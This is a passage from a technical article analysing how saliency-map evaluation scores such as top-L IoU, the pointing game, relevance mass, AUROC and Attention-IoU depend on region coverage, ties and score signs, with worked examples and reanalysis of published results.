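Small annotation decisions can move an image across these limits. In the earlier example, adding a small margin around a box raised its coverage from 0.64 to 0.81. This raises a random map's score from about 0.47, just below the pass mark, to 0.68, and even the worst possible map would score 0.62. *Extremal Contours* merges multiple annotations of an image into a single region, which can increase coverage but never reduce it.

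Compared with free thresholds, the top-L rule lowers the score that an uninformed map can reach. With a free threshold, the mask can cover the whole image and score $p$, which is higher than the $p/(2-p)$ an uninformed map scores under the top-L rule, unless the region fills the input. But the improvement is small at high coverage, where it matters most. At a coverage of 0.9, the rule lowers the uninformed score from 0.90 to 0.82.

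### An example with 100 cells

On a 10 by 10 grid where the region covers 90 cells and the background covers ten, the mask keeps 90 cells and leaves out ten.

| Map | Hits | Background cells left out | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90 | 10 | 90/90 = 1.000 |
| Very good | 88 | 8 | 88/92 = 0.957 |
| Random, on average | 81 | 1 | 81/99 = 0.818 |
| Worst possible | 80 | 0 | 80/100 = 0.800 |

The map with 88 hits correctly leaves out eight of the ten background cells. A random map would do that well about once in 100 million attempts, yet a typical random map scores only 0.14 lower. In 33% of cases, a random map leaves out no background cells and gets the same score as the worst possible map.

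The map that scores 0.82 contains no information about the region, while the map that scores 0.96 is nearly perfect. A reader comparing the two scores could easily conclude that both maps are good and the second is slightly better.

### Published scores close to chance

Some papers report the hit rate under the name relevance rank accuracy, and their results show how closely it can follow coverage. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested five attribution methods on 11 networks, using X-rays of patients with COVID-19, X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, and photographs of pets. Each dataset gives 55 average hit rates, one for each pair of method and network. The baseline is the average coverage, because that equals a random map's average hit rate.

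| Dataset | Average coverage | Range of hit rates | Highest hit rate relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 | 2.4 times |
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.195–0.377 | 2.1 times |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.293–0.458 | 1.5 times |

Cedro and Chlebus point out that the pet photographs have the highest scores of the three datasets, but the order is reversed relative to chance. They suggest that the small regions on the collapsed-lung X-rays make the score more sensitive to small errors. This is plausible, but a random map would also score only 0.014 on those X-rays. The chance baseline is approximate because the coverage figures describe each dataset's annotated masks, while the hit rates come from samples of test images. The paper's main finding, that larger networks don't consistently have better maps, is less affected because it compares networks on the same dataset.

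Satellite and aerial images have higher coverage, since a forest or a field often fills most of the frame. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, ran five attribution methods on three such datasets and, unusually, scored random maps as well. The random maps had average hit rates between 0.37 and 0.42, and the real methods between 0.43 and 0.50. The best method on each dataset was only 0.06 to 0.11 better than random, so 0.50 is a weaker result than the moderately good one it would appear to be without the baseline.

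Klotz and colleagues also tested the scores themselves. A useful score should change little when a small disturbance leaves the model's prediction unchanged, and respond when a larger one changes the prediction. The hit rate and a related score with a fixed number of pixels had the lowest overall reliability of the ten scores tested, at 0.52 and 0.51, compared with 0.79 for the best. Both were stable under small disturbances but responded poorly to large ones. They attribute this to images that contain a single class. In these images the region is the entire image, so every map scores 1 whatever happens to the model.

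On the dataset with the fewest classes per image, the random maps scored 0.37 on the hit rate but 0.59 on the related score, although the expected value of both should be the average coverage. The gap probably comes from how the software computes or averages the two scores. This is a good reason to run random maps through the same code as the real ones, rather than relying only on a formula.

The underlying problem is known, though papers don't always correct for it. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) measures how many of the top 20% of pixels fall inside an object. It warns that any pixel is more likely to be inside a larger mask and that readers should interpret its results with this in mind.

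### The score depends on the lowest-ranked elements

When the region is large, the mask keeps nearly everything, so the elements it leaves out decide the score. Let $m$ be the number of background elements among the $N - L$ lowest-ranked ones. The other $N - L - m$ background elements are in the mask, so the number of hits is $2L - N + m$ and

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{2L - N + m}{N - m}.$$

For a given image, $N$ and $L$ are fixed, so the score depends only on $m$. In the 100-cell example, it depends on which ten cells rank last, and the order of the other 90 has no effect. A map that ranks the feature the model relies on most first gets the same IoU as a map that ranks it 90th, if the last ten cells are the same in both.

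This is a strange way to test a saliency map, because people usually look at the highest scores, and attribution methods often leave the rest of the input close to zero. Suppose a map correctly highlights 20 cells inside the 90-cell region and gives the other 80 cells random low scores. The mask then contains the 20 highlighted cells and 70 of the other 80. Since 70 of those 80 cells lie in the region, we expect 70 × 70/80 = 61.25 more hits. The total of 81.25 hits gives an IoU of about 0.823, compared with 0.818 for a random map. Finding 20 correct cells therefore adds only 0.005 to the score, whereas the same map would score 1 if those 20 cells were the whole region.

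Errors at the top of the ranking affect IoU just as little. A map whose ten highest scores are all on background cells has an IoU of 0.80, only 0.02 below chance, even though its heatmap would appear to highlight only background.

Testing the low end of a ranking can be useful if done deliberately. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) scores the two ends separately, checking whether the top 1% of pixels lie inside the annotated object and whether the bottom 1% lie in the background. With top-L IoU, coverage determines which end is tested, so averaging over images with different coverage mixes the two tests.

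### Ties and zeros

Many maps give the same score to many elements. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, and other methods score whole patches and copy each patch's score to all its pixels. If the cutoff falls within a group of tied elements, the map doesn't determine which of them to keep, and most software selects them by the order in which they are stored.

The way a program orders tied cells can change the IoU of a blank map. Suppose the background is the top row of the grid, the 90-cell region is the other nine rows, and every cell has a score of zero. A program that sorts from high to low and leaves tied cells in reading order keeps the first nine rows, which gives 80 hits and an IoU of 0.80. A program that sorts from low to high, also leaving ties in reading order, and takes the last 90 cells keeps exactly the region, which gives an IoU of 1.00.

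Zeros are a particular problem at high coverage because the mask is so large. A sparse map with 20 non-zero cells can fill a 10-cell mask without using any zeros, but a 90-cell mask must include 70 zeros.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) describes the same problem in a study of driving data. Among the top 20% of video frames, ranked by a score based on a braking controller, 74% were tied at zero. Among the top 30%, 83% were. Breaking ties by row order made two independent systems select the same early frames, so they appeared to agree. The paper also notes that two programs can match to three decimal places because both use the same sorting convention, so their agreement doesn't show that the convention is sound.

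Its remedies carry over to saliency maps. One is to break ties at random and average over several draws. The other is to compute the expected result exactly. If $a$ elements score above the tied value, $a_G$ of them in the region, and the tied group has $t$ elements, $t_G$ of them in the region, then the expected number of hits is

$$a_G + (L - a)\,\frac{t_G}{t}.$$

For a blank map, $a = 0$ and the whole input is tied, so the formula gives $L \times L/N$, which is the chance result. For the sparse map with 20 correct cells, it gives 81.25 again. So a map full of zeros has the same expected hit rate as one with random low scores in place of the zeros.

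Papers sometimes use more generous conventions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) states that an all-zero map stays at zero after rescaling, and that a tie for the highest value counts as a hit if any of the tied pixels lies inside the object, so a blank map would always be a hit. Because the paper states this rule, readers can account for it.

### Positive and negative scores

Attribution methods often give negative scores to elements that count against the predicted class. The first step of the procedure can sort elements by signed value, which puts strongly negative elements last, or by absolute value, which puts them first.

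On a large region, the choice between ranking by signed value and by absolute value can determine the score. Suppose a map gives the ten background cells a score of −1 and every cell in the region a small positive score. Ranking by signed value puts the background last and gives an IoU of 1.00, while ranking by absolute value puts it first and gives 0.80, the lowest possible score. Either ranking can be appropriate, depending on whether the goal is to find the cells that supported the prediction or those that influenced it in either direction.

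*SmoothGrad* (2017) found that whether signed or absolute gradient values work better depends on the data. In a collection of handwritten digits that are always white, a positive gradient is evidence for the class. On ImageNet photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures, possibly because the gradient's sign depends on context. The gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, although both are evidence of a ball.

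Combining channels involves a similar choice. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) states that it ranks pixels by the signed sum of their red, green and blue scores. Under a signed sum, a pixel with channel scores of +0.5, −0.5 and 0 gets a total of zero, the same as a pixel that had no influence. The choice doesn't always matter. When Bertolini and colleagues combined a network's internal channels by their mean, mean absolute value or variance, precision against pathologists' outlines was almost identical. But their masks kept the top of the ranking, and when the region is large, the score depends on which pixels are at the bottom, where negative scores end up.

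### Coarse grids

Some maps have far fewer independent scores than pixels. Grad-CAM computes its scores on the grid of a late network layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For many networks with inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, that grid has only 7 by 7 cells.

Suppose the region covers 44 of the 49 cells, a coverage of 0.90. The mask leaves out five cells, and the number of those that are background can be anything from zero to five. Only six scores are possible:

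| Background cells left out | IoU | Share of random maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.796 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.833 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.872 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.913 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.956 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1.000 | less than 0.0001% |

Moving one cell across the cut changes the score by about 0.04. If two methods score 0.833 and 0.796 on an image, the difference is a single cell, and more than a third of random maps would do at least as well as the better method. Enlarging the map to 50,176 pixels allows many more scores, because the cut can then pass through the blurred edge between two cells, but the order of the pixels still depends on the same 49 numbers.

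Coarse units also produce ties. One method that Cedro and Chlebus tested shuffles 16-by-16-pixel patches and gives all 256 pixels in a patch the same score. The average outlined area on the collapsed-lung X-rays is 709 pixels. For a region of that size, the mask consists of the two highest-ranked patches and 197 pixels from a third, and the tie-breaking rule picks those 197 pixels. Klotz and colleagues ran LIME with 15 segments per image, so a typical tied group contains hundreds or thousands of pixels.

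Authors can report all of these choices in a few words. In one item of their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state the size of the units they scored, how they grouped them and how they transformed the scores for display. For top-L IoU, authors also need to give their tie-breaking rule.

### Two tests with small regions

The rule works well when the region is small. Two older studies show this with planted signals, on networks that were small even then.

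Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, generated 64×64-pixel images with up to three white objects on a black background: a letter, a 10×10-pixel box and a 4×4-pixel box. They controlled which objects determined the label, trained a network on the images, and checked its accuracy on every combination of objects to confirm that it had learned the intended rule. Before ranking the pixels, they averaged each map over the colour channels and blurred it. The blur also spreads isolated high values to neighbouring pixels, which breaks some of the ties at zero.

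When the label depends only on the larger box, the region has 100 of the 4,096 pixels, a coverage of 0.024. A random map is expected to place two or three of its top 100 pixels in the box and score about 0.01. A map needs 67 in the box to reach the pass mark of 0.5. Kim and colleagues call 0.5 lenient for such simple images, but at this coverage a random map has no realistic chance of reaching it.

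Most of the methods also averaged above 0.5 in the easier cases, where the network relied on a single object. In the harder cases, where it relied on several objects together, for example by answering "yes" only if both boxes were present, every method averaged below 0.5. The pattern was similar on two larger networks. If the objects had filled three quarters of each image, every method would have scored at least 0.5 in both settings.

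Kim and colleagues nevertheless preferred a different score for their main results, based on the share of the total attribution that falls on an object. Their reason, which applies at any coverage, is that IoU can miss attribution on an irrelevant object. In a constructed example, the map gives a value of 1 to the correct object, 0.8 to an irrelevant one and almost nothing to the background. The top 247 pixels are exactly the 247 pixels of the correct object, so the IoU is 1 with that object and 0 with the irrelevant one, although the irrelevant object holds 24% of the total attribution. They also object that the number of pixels to keep is arbitrary, even if the object's size is an intuitive choice, and show an Integrated Gradients map whose IoU changes considerably as that number varies.

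In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) used top-L IoU to test DiET, a method that fine-tunes a network to ignore irrelevant parts of an image while learning a mask of the relevant ones. They added a small, barely visible patch of noise to every chest X-ray labelled "normal" and trained a network to tell normal X-rays from those showing pneumonia. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which confirmed that the network relied on the patch alone. A second test used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with smaller digits and noise as distractions.

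| Method | Chest X-rays | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.821 | 0.461 |
| FullGrad | 0.528 | 0.389 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.045 | 0.252 |
| Plain gradient | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.000 | 0.295 |

The X-ray scores range from no overlap to close agreement. For a single image, an IoU of 0.821 means that about 90% of the kept pixels lie in the patch. Grad-CAM scored zero because its maps tended to favour the centre of the image and could not highlight a patch near the edge. The comparison isn't entirely even, because DiET changes the network as well as the map, but gaps this large can't be due to mask size or chance.

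Bhalla and colleagues then trained networks to produce misleading gradients without losing accuracy. On the X-rays, the score for FullGrad, which combines gradients from all the network's layers, fell from 0.528 to 0.004, while DiET's fell only to 0.631. If the patch had covered 90% of each X-ray, FullGrad's score could not have dropped below 0.80.

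## Scores that use the whole map, its ranking or a single point

Many papers score a saliency map without converting it to a mask. They check whether the highest score falls inside the ground-truth region, add up the scores inside it, or compare the full ranking of elements with that region. These methods fix some of the faults of IoU, but with most of them an uninformative map still scores higher as the region grows. The uninformative baselines here are a uniform map, which gives every element the same positive score, and a noise map, which gives each element an independent random score between 0 and 1.

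### The pointing game

The pointing game counts an image as a hit if the map's highest-scored element lies in the ground-truth region, and a method's score is its share of hits. It needs no threshold, and a map that highlights only part of an object, such as the front of a bus, can still be a hit.

A random point lands in the region with probability $p$, so the chance score in the pointing game rises from 0.1 when the region fills a tenth of the image to 0.9 when it fills nine tenths. Unlike top-L IoU, the pointing game can still give a bad map zero at high coverage. On the 100-cell grid with a 90-cell region, a map with its ten highest scores on the ten background cells is a miss in the pointing game but had a top-L IoU of 0.80.

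Always pointing at the centre of the image is an uninformed strategy that can beat pointing at random. Arras and colleagues note that it already does well on photographs. This is partly because a box that covers more than half of an image must be more than half as wide and more than half as high, so it contains the centre wherever it lies. Pointing at the centre therefore scores 100% whenever the region is a single box with coverage above 0.5.

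Smaller boxes also favour the centre. Suppose a square box lies at a random position inside a square image. Its side is $\sqrt{p}$ of the image's width, and it always contains the centre once $p$ reaches 0.25. Below that, the probability is

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{p}}{1 - \sqrt{p}}\right)^2,$$

which is 0.21 at a coverage of 0.1, about twice the chance level of a random point. Photographers' habit of centring their subject raises it further.

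Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, object that classifying a map as a hit or a miss gives too little information about it. In one of their examples, a map for "zebra" has 61.6% of its total score on the zebras, while a map for "person" has only 14.7% on people and the rest spread over the picture, yet both are hits. In two other examples, the maps have 64.6% and 52.6% of their score on the right object, a horse and a boat respectively, but both are misses because the highest pixel falls just outside the object.

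A score with two values per image also needs many images to distinguish a method from random pointing. At a coverage of 0.9, random pointing on 100 images gives 90 hits on average, with a standard deviation of three. A method with a true hit rate of 95% averages 95 hits, which is less than two standard deviations higher.

### The share of the total score inside the region

A natural remedy is to use every score in the map. If $a_i$ is the score of element $i$ and no score is negative, the share of the total inside the region is

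$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i}.$$

Arras and colleagues call this relevance mass accuracy. Other papers call it the energy-based pointing game, and Raatikainen and Rahtu's Weighting Game is the same calculation with a slightly enlarged region.

A uniform map has a mass of exactly $p$, and a noise map has $p$ on average. The lowest possible mass is zero at any coverage below 1, because a map can put its whole score on the background. Any map with no score outside the region gets the top mass of 1, even if only one pixel is non-zero. Mass therefore doesn't penalize a map for correctly highlighting only a small part of a large object, but it also doesn't measure how much of the region the map highlights.

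The scores must be non-negative for the formula to give a share of the total. If the scores inside the region add up to 3 and those outside to −2, the formula gives 3/(3 − 2) = 3, but a share can't exceed 1. Researchers therefore discard negative scores, take absolute values or square the scores first, and these choices can give different results.

Published mass scores are often close to what a uniform map would get. Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020), in *SS-CAM*, compared six methods related to Grad-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. With VGG-16, all six methods put between 39.7% and 40.3% of their score inside the object's box. Objects cover 35.8% of an ImageNet image on average, so a uniform map would probably score around 36%. The best method was about four percentage points above that and 0.6 points above the worst method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the margins are small,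 but they still present the result as evidence of better localisation on two of their three networks.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, by Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), shows a similar pattern with larger boxes. It scores eight gradient-based methods on 1,500 ImageNet photographs whose boxes cover up to 80% of the image. On a standard network, the masses run from 0.46 to 0.55. The paper doesn't report the average coverage, but two other scores allow a rough estimate. About half the pixels inside the box have a positive plain gradient, and the overlap between the positive pixels and the box is 0.33. If that overlap is an ordinary IoU and the positive pixels are scattered at random, the boxes fill about half the image on average, since a random half of an image has an IoU of 0.33 with a box of that size. A uniform map would then have a mass of about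 0.5, and several of the eight methods would be no better than chance.

The same paper's main comparison is more reliable. On a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, the masses rise to between 0.60 and 0.74. The photographs come from the same collection, so a difference in coverage is unlikely to explain the rise. The paper also notes that some boxes miss relevant objects and others are too big to isolate the relevant features.

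Raatikainen and Rahtu tested six methods on four networks, using outlined objects from COCO. They widened every outline by four pixels on each side, because an object's edge may also affect the network's output. This enlarges small objects proportionally more. A square 20 pixels wide becomes 28 pixels wide and nearly doubles in area, while one 200 pixels wide gains only 8%. A uniform map's score rises by the same proportions.

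Raatikainen and Rahtu's best result for Grad-CAM is a mass of 30.5%, on the ResNet-50 network. On another network, Grad-CAM scored 14.6%, which they describe as worse than randomly distributed saliency. The chance level must therefore be above 14.6%, and the best result is at most about twice chance. For objects that fill less than a tenth of the image, Grad-CAM's 30.5% falls to 11.9%. They conclude that methods don't always detect small objects well, but a uniform map's score would also fall sharply on these objects because they cover less of the image. We can't separate the two explanations without knowing the small objects' average coverage.

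In the pointing game, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 hits the object in 38.0% of cases, while 30.5% of its saliency mass falls on the object. A random point and a uniform map have nearly the same expected score, so different chance levels don't explain the gap. The map's highest pixel is on the object more often than its share of mass there would suggest.

### A few extreme values

Mass depends on the sizes of the scores, so a handful of very large ones can decide it. Take an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a score of 1, and raise five of them to 2,000. Those five pixels now hold half of the total score. The mass depends almost entirely on where they are:

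| Position of the five pixels | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Outside the region | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The other 9,995 pixels carry no information in any of these cases. If the five pixels fall at random, the average mass over many images is still $p$, so extreme values alone don't raise the average score. But they make the score of a single image much less stable, and mass then works much like the pointing game, with a few pixels instead of one.

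In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) compared attribution methods on 11,849 ImageNet photographs whose bounding boxes covered less than 33% of the image. When they scored each method by the share of its total attribution inside the box, the plain gradient ranked best on ResNet-50 because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum. They therefore rejected this score and used the hit rate instead.

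The order changed completely when the methods were ranked by hit rate. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored 0.259, the lowest of the real methods, while random maps scored 0.167. The best score, 0.620, went to Schulz and colleagues' own method, which adds noise inside the network to find which parts of an image aren't needed for the prediction. The plain gradient also did poorly on another test, in which Schulz and colleagues removed square tiles from each image, from most to least important and in the opposite order, and measured how differently the network's confidence fell between the two orders. With tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, random maps scored 0, the plain gradient 0.002 and the best method 0.573.

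The plain gradient's high mass was calculated correctly, and its most extreme pixels must usually have been inside the boxes for it to score highest. But a reader would take a high mass to mean that most of the map is on the object, which was not true of the plain gradient.

Rescaling the scores can change the mass even when it preserves their ranking. Suppose ten region elements have a score of 0.8 and 90 background elements have 0.1. The mass is 8/17 = 0.47. Squaring every score raises it to 6.4/7.3 = 0.88. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining a pixel's three colour channels into one number and found that sums of squares gave the best masses.

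### One object or all objects

Arras and colleagues based their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, on questions about scenes partly because the object in an image-classification picture is often in the middle and takes up much of the image. The objects in their scenes lie at random positions.

Arras and colleagues trained a network to answer questions about scenes and tested ten attribution methods on new scenes. The 39,761 simple questions each ask about a single object, such as its material or colour, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly. They scored the methods only on those correct answers, because a wrong answer can come from using the wrong object. In one scene the network answered that a yellow ball was brown, apparently because it had used a small brown cylinder, and every method's mass on the ball was zero.

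Arras and colleagues reported mass alongside relevance rank accuracy, which is the hit rate $h$ and therefore orders maps of any one image exactly as top-L IoU does. They criticise IoU for favouring maps that cover the whole object, since a network may use only part of it, and consider both of their scores free of this fault. Mass is free of it, but a perfect rank accuracy still requires every pixel of the object to rank above every pixel outside it.

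Arras and colleagues scored each map against two regions, the target object and all the objects in the scene. On average, the target object covers 2.6% of the image and all the objects together cover 16.2%.

| Method | Mass, target | Mass, all objects | Rank, target | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
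| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Chance (average coverage) | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output back through the layers and divides it among the neurons in proportion to their contributions. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, while SmoothGrad takes their mean.

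Mass rises for every method when the region grows, because the maps stay the same and the larger region contains the smaller one. Grad-CAM's mass more than triples, from 0.09 to 0.32, but its ratio to chance falls from about 3.4 to 2.

Rank accuracy can fall when the ground-truth region grows, because the list of top pixels grows to match the region's size. SmoothGrad's rank accuracy is 49% when the region is the target object and 34% when it is all the objects together, so its highest scores are more reliable than its middling ones. Integrated Gradients' rank accuracy rises from 53% to 72%, because many of its high scores that miss the target are on other objects.

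The two best methods also differ much less on the larger region. LRP's mass is 0.14 higher than that of Integrated Gradients on the target object, but 0.01 lower on all the objects. Arras and colleagues treat the all-objects region only as a weak sanity check, since the plain grey background can't help to answer the questions.

The 100,000 complex questions, which can involve comparing or counting objects, don't always have one obvious region, so Arras and colleagues built four for each question. These range from the few objects that the question singles out to every object in the scene. From the smallest region to the largest, average coverage rises from 0.05 to 0.16, LRP's mass from 0.82 to 0.96 and Grad-CAM's mass from 0.15 to 0.34, whereas Guided Backprop's rank accuracy rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. The choice of region can therefore change the mass considerably even when the network,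 the question and the map stay the same.

When Arras and colleagues kept only targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's mass rose from 0.09 to 0.29. They attribute the general rise in scores to easier questions, because this selection removes small objects and many partly hidden ones. Size alone could explain the rise in Grad-CAM's mass, since the selected objects are between 2.3 and 4.8 times as large as the average target and the mass is 3.2 times as high. Size can't explain the plain gradient's rise from 0.49 to 0.82, or the rise in Grad-CAM's rank accuracy from 0.17 to 0.55, because none of these objects covers more than 12.5% of the image.

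The table shows each method with the settings that Arras and colleagues selected because they gave the highest scores on the target objects. Some settings made a large difference. With the usual black starting image, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both mass and rank accuracy. Starting from an image of the average colour worked much better, probably because the background of every scene is grey.

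They also checked that the target object is a sensible ground-truth region for this network. A question about colour can only be answered from the object, so they repeated the test on colour questions alone. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, which suggests that the network also relies mainly on the target object for the other questions.

### The whole ranking, with region and background weighed separately

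AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the ranking without cutting it at any point. It is the probability that a random element of the region has a higher score than a random element of the background, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(a_i > a_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_i = a_j), \qquad i \in G,\ j \notin G.$$

A uniform map gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and a noise map gets 0.5 on average because either element of a pair is equally likely to be higher. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a reversed one gets 0. None of these scores depends on the coverage $p$.

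AUROC avoids the problem because it compares each region element with every background element, however few there are. On the 100-cell grid, the ten background cells and 90 region cells make 900 pairs, and each background cell appears in 90 of them. IoU ignores background cells that the mask correctly leaves out, but in AUROC the background as a whole carries as much weight as the region.

At low coverage, AUROC can overrate a map. Suppose the region has ten of 1,000 elements, and a map ranks 40 background elements first, followed by the ten region elements. Each region element outranks 950 of the 990 background elements, so the AUROC is 0.96. But the map misses in the pointing game, its hit rate is zero, and a person looking at the heatmap would see only background highlighted.

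High coverage also makes AUROC vary more by chance. On a Grad-CAM grid of 49 cells with 44 in the region, a random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.08 when the region and background are about equal in size. An AUROC of 0.64 on one such image is therefore weak evidence that the map ranks cells better than chance, although an average over many images can still be informative. When the region fills the whole input, AUROC is undefined because there are no background cells to compare against. An undefined score is preferable to the hit rate, which gives every map a perfect score on such an image.

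AUROC also expects the map to find the whole region. Take the sparse map with 20 correct cells in the 90-cell region and zeros elsewhere. The highlighted cells win all their comparisons and the other 70 tie, so the AUROC is

$$\frac{20}{90} \times 1 + \frac{70}{90} \times 0.5 = 0.61.$$

If the network uses only those 20 cells, the map is perfect and the score is too low. The score is still clearly above 0.5, whereas the top-L IoU of the same map was only 0.005 above chance.

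Another score with a fixed chance level is the average map value inside the region minus the average outside it. The difference is zero for a uniform map and zero on average for a noise map, whatever the coverage. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used it to find images on which networks rely on the background. They collected outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, computed Grad-CAM maps and sorted the images by this difference. Of the scores they tried, this one revealed the most interesting failures. The lowest-scoring images included ships where the map highlighted the water, and birds where it highlighted branches or a bird feeder.

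Unlike AUROC, the difference between the average inside the region and the average outside it depends on the scale of the map. A map with 0.2 on every region element and zero elsewhere has a perfect ranking but a difference of only 0.2. Extreme values can also distort the difference, and at high coverage the outside average comes from very few elements.

### Average precision

Average precision also uses the full ranking. It is the mean of $L$ precision values, one for each element of the region, computed over that element and all those ranked above it. Choe and colleagues used this measure over pixels for the OpenImages results mentioned earlier. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking than AUROC does. For the map that put 40 background elements ahead of a ten-element region, average precision is 0.12, while AUROC is 0.96.

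That advantage comes with a chance level that depends on coverage. In a random ranking the precision is about $p$ at every point, so the average precision is also about $p$. The floor is high as well. If all the background elements come first, the precision starts at zero but climbs as the region elements follow, and for an input with many elements the average is

$$1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

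At a coverage of 0.9, this is 0.74. A random map scores 0.90 and a perfect map scores 1, so the gap between them is 0.10, smaller than the 0.18 for top-L IoU.

Treating the background as the target reverses the imbalance. Average precision then ranks elements from the lowest score to the highest and measures how well the map gives its lowest scores to the background. When the background fills a tenth of the input, chance drops to 0.10 and the minimum to 0.05, while a perfect map still gets 1.

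Maps with many zeros do badly on this version. The map with 20 correct cells gives zero to all ten background cells and to 70 cells of the region. Only one in eight of these 80 tied cells is background, so for a larger input with the same proportions the map's average precision is 0.125, barely above chance. This score is therefore of little use for checking whether the highlighted cells are correct. If a dataset mixes small and large regions, always choosing the rarer class as the target also means averaging scores from two different tests.

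### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats the map and the true mask as two long lists of numbers and measures the angle between them. For a mask of ones and zeros it is

$$\cos = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} a_i}{\sqrt{L}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^2}}.$$

A uniform map, with $a_i = 1$ everywhere, scores $L/(\sqrt{L}\sqrt{N}) = \sqrt{p}$. This chance level is 0.32 at a coverage of 0.1 and 0.95 at 0.9, which is higher than the chance level of mass because $\sqrt{p}$ is larger than $p$. A noise map scores about $0.87\sqrt{p}$, because the variation in its scores makes the second square root larger relative to their mean.

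A compact map can easily have a lower cosine similarity than a uniform one. If a map highlights a share $f$ of the region evenly and nothing else, its cosine similarity is $\sqrt{f}$, so it scores higher than the uniform map only if $f$ is greater than $p$. On the 90-cell region, the map with 20 correct cells scores $\sqrt{20/90} = 0.47$, about half the uniform map's score.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) checked which scores that don't require a marked region agreed best with the cosine similarity between a map and the true shape. They placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds had the same distribution for every shape, so they gave no clue to the correct class, and the networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly.

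Cosine similarity is a more reasonable choice in this setting, because the dataset includes very small shapes. A uniform map scores only 0.10 on a shape that covers 1% of the image. But the shapes vary in size, and the same map would score 0.40 on one that covers 16%, so a difference in cosine similarity between two images can reflect the size of the shapes as well as the quality of the maps.

The paper also tests several scores on deliberately trivial maps, including one with 0.5 at every pixel except two. This map did about as well as real ones on Average Drop, which measures how much confidence the network loses when it sees only the highlighted parts. Its cosine similarity would be almost exactly $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the fraction of the image that the ground-truth region covers. That is low for the small shapes but would be close to perfect for a region that filled most of the image.

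### Attention-IoU

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, generalise IoU so that it can compare two graded maps. Each map is first divided by its sum, so that its scores add up to 1. If $a_i$ and $g_i$ are the resulting values for the saliency map and the region, the score is

$$\text{Attention-IoU} = \frac{\sum_i a_i g_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i + g_i}{2}\right)^2}.$$

Serianni and colleagues' score is 1 when two maps are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The researchers wanted it not to depend on size, because the features they studied in photographs of faces, such as hair and eyes, differ greatly in area.

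For a uniform map, $a_i = 1/N$ everywhere, and $g_i = 1/(pN)$ inside the region and zero outside. The numerator is then $1/N$. The denominator is a quarter of $1/N + 1/(pN) + 2/N$, where the three terms come from squaring the sum. Dividing gives

$$\frac{4}{3 + 1/p} = \frac{4p}{1 + 3p}.$$

The uniform map scores 0.31 at a coverage $p$ of 0.1 and 0.97 at 0.9, so an uninformative map's score depends heavily on the size of the region. A map that evenly highlights a share $f$ of the region scores $4f/(1+3f)$, which again beats the uniform map only if $f$ is greater than $p$. The map with 20 correct cells in the 90-cell region scores 0.53.

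Serianni and colleagues correctly prove that the score stays the same when the map and the region grow or shrink together. Ordinary IoU has this property too. If both masks double in width and height, the intersection and the union each become four times as large, so their ratio doesn't change. But the proof doesn't cover maps that don't shrink with the object, such as a uniform map, or a coarse Grad-CAM map when the object becomes smaller than one cell of its grid. Serianni and colleagues use Grad-CAM maps, so this limitation applies to their own scores.

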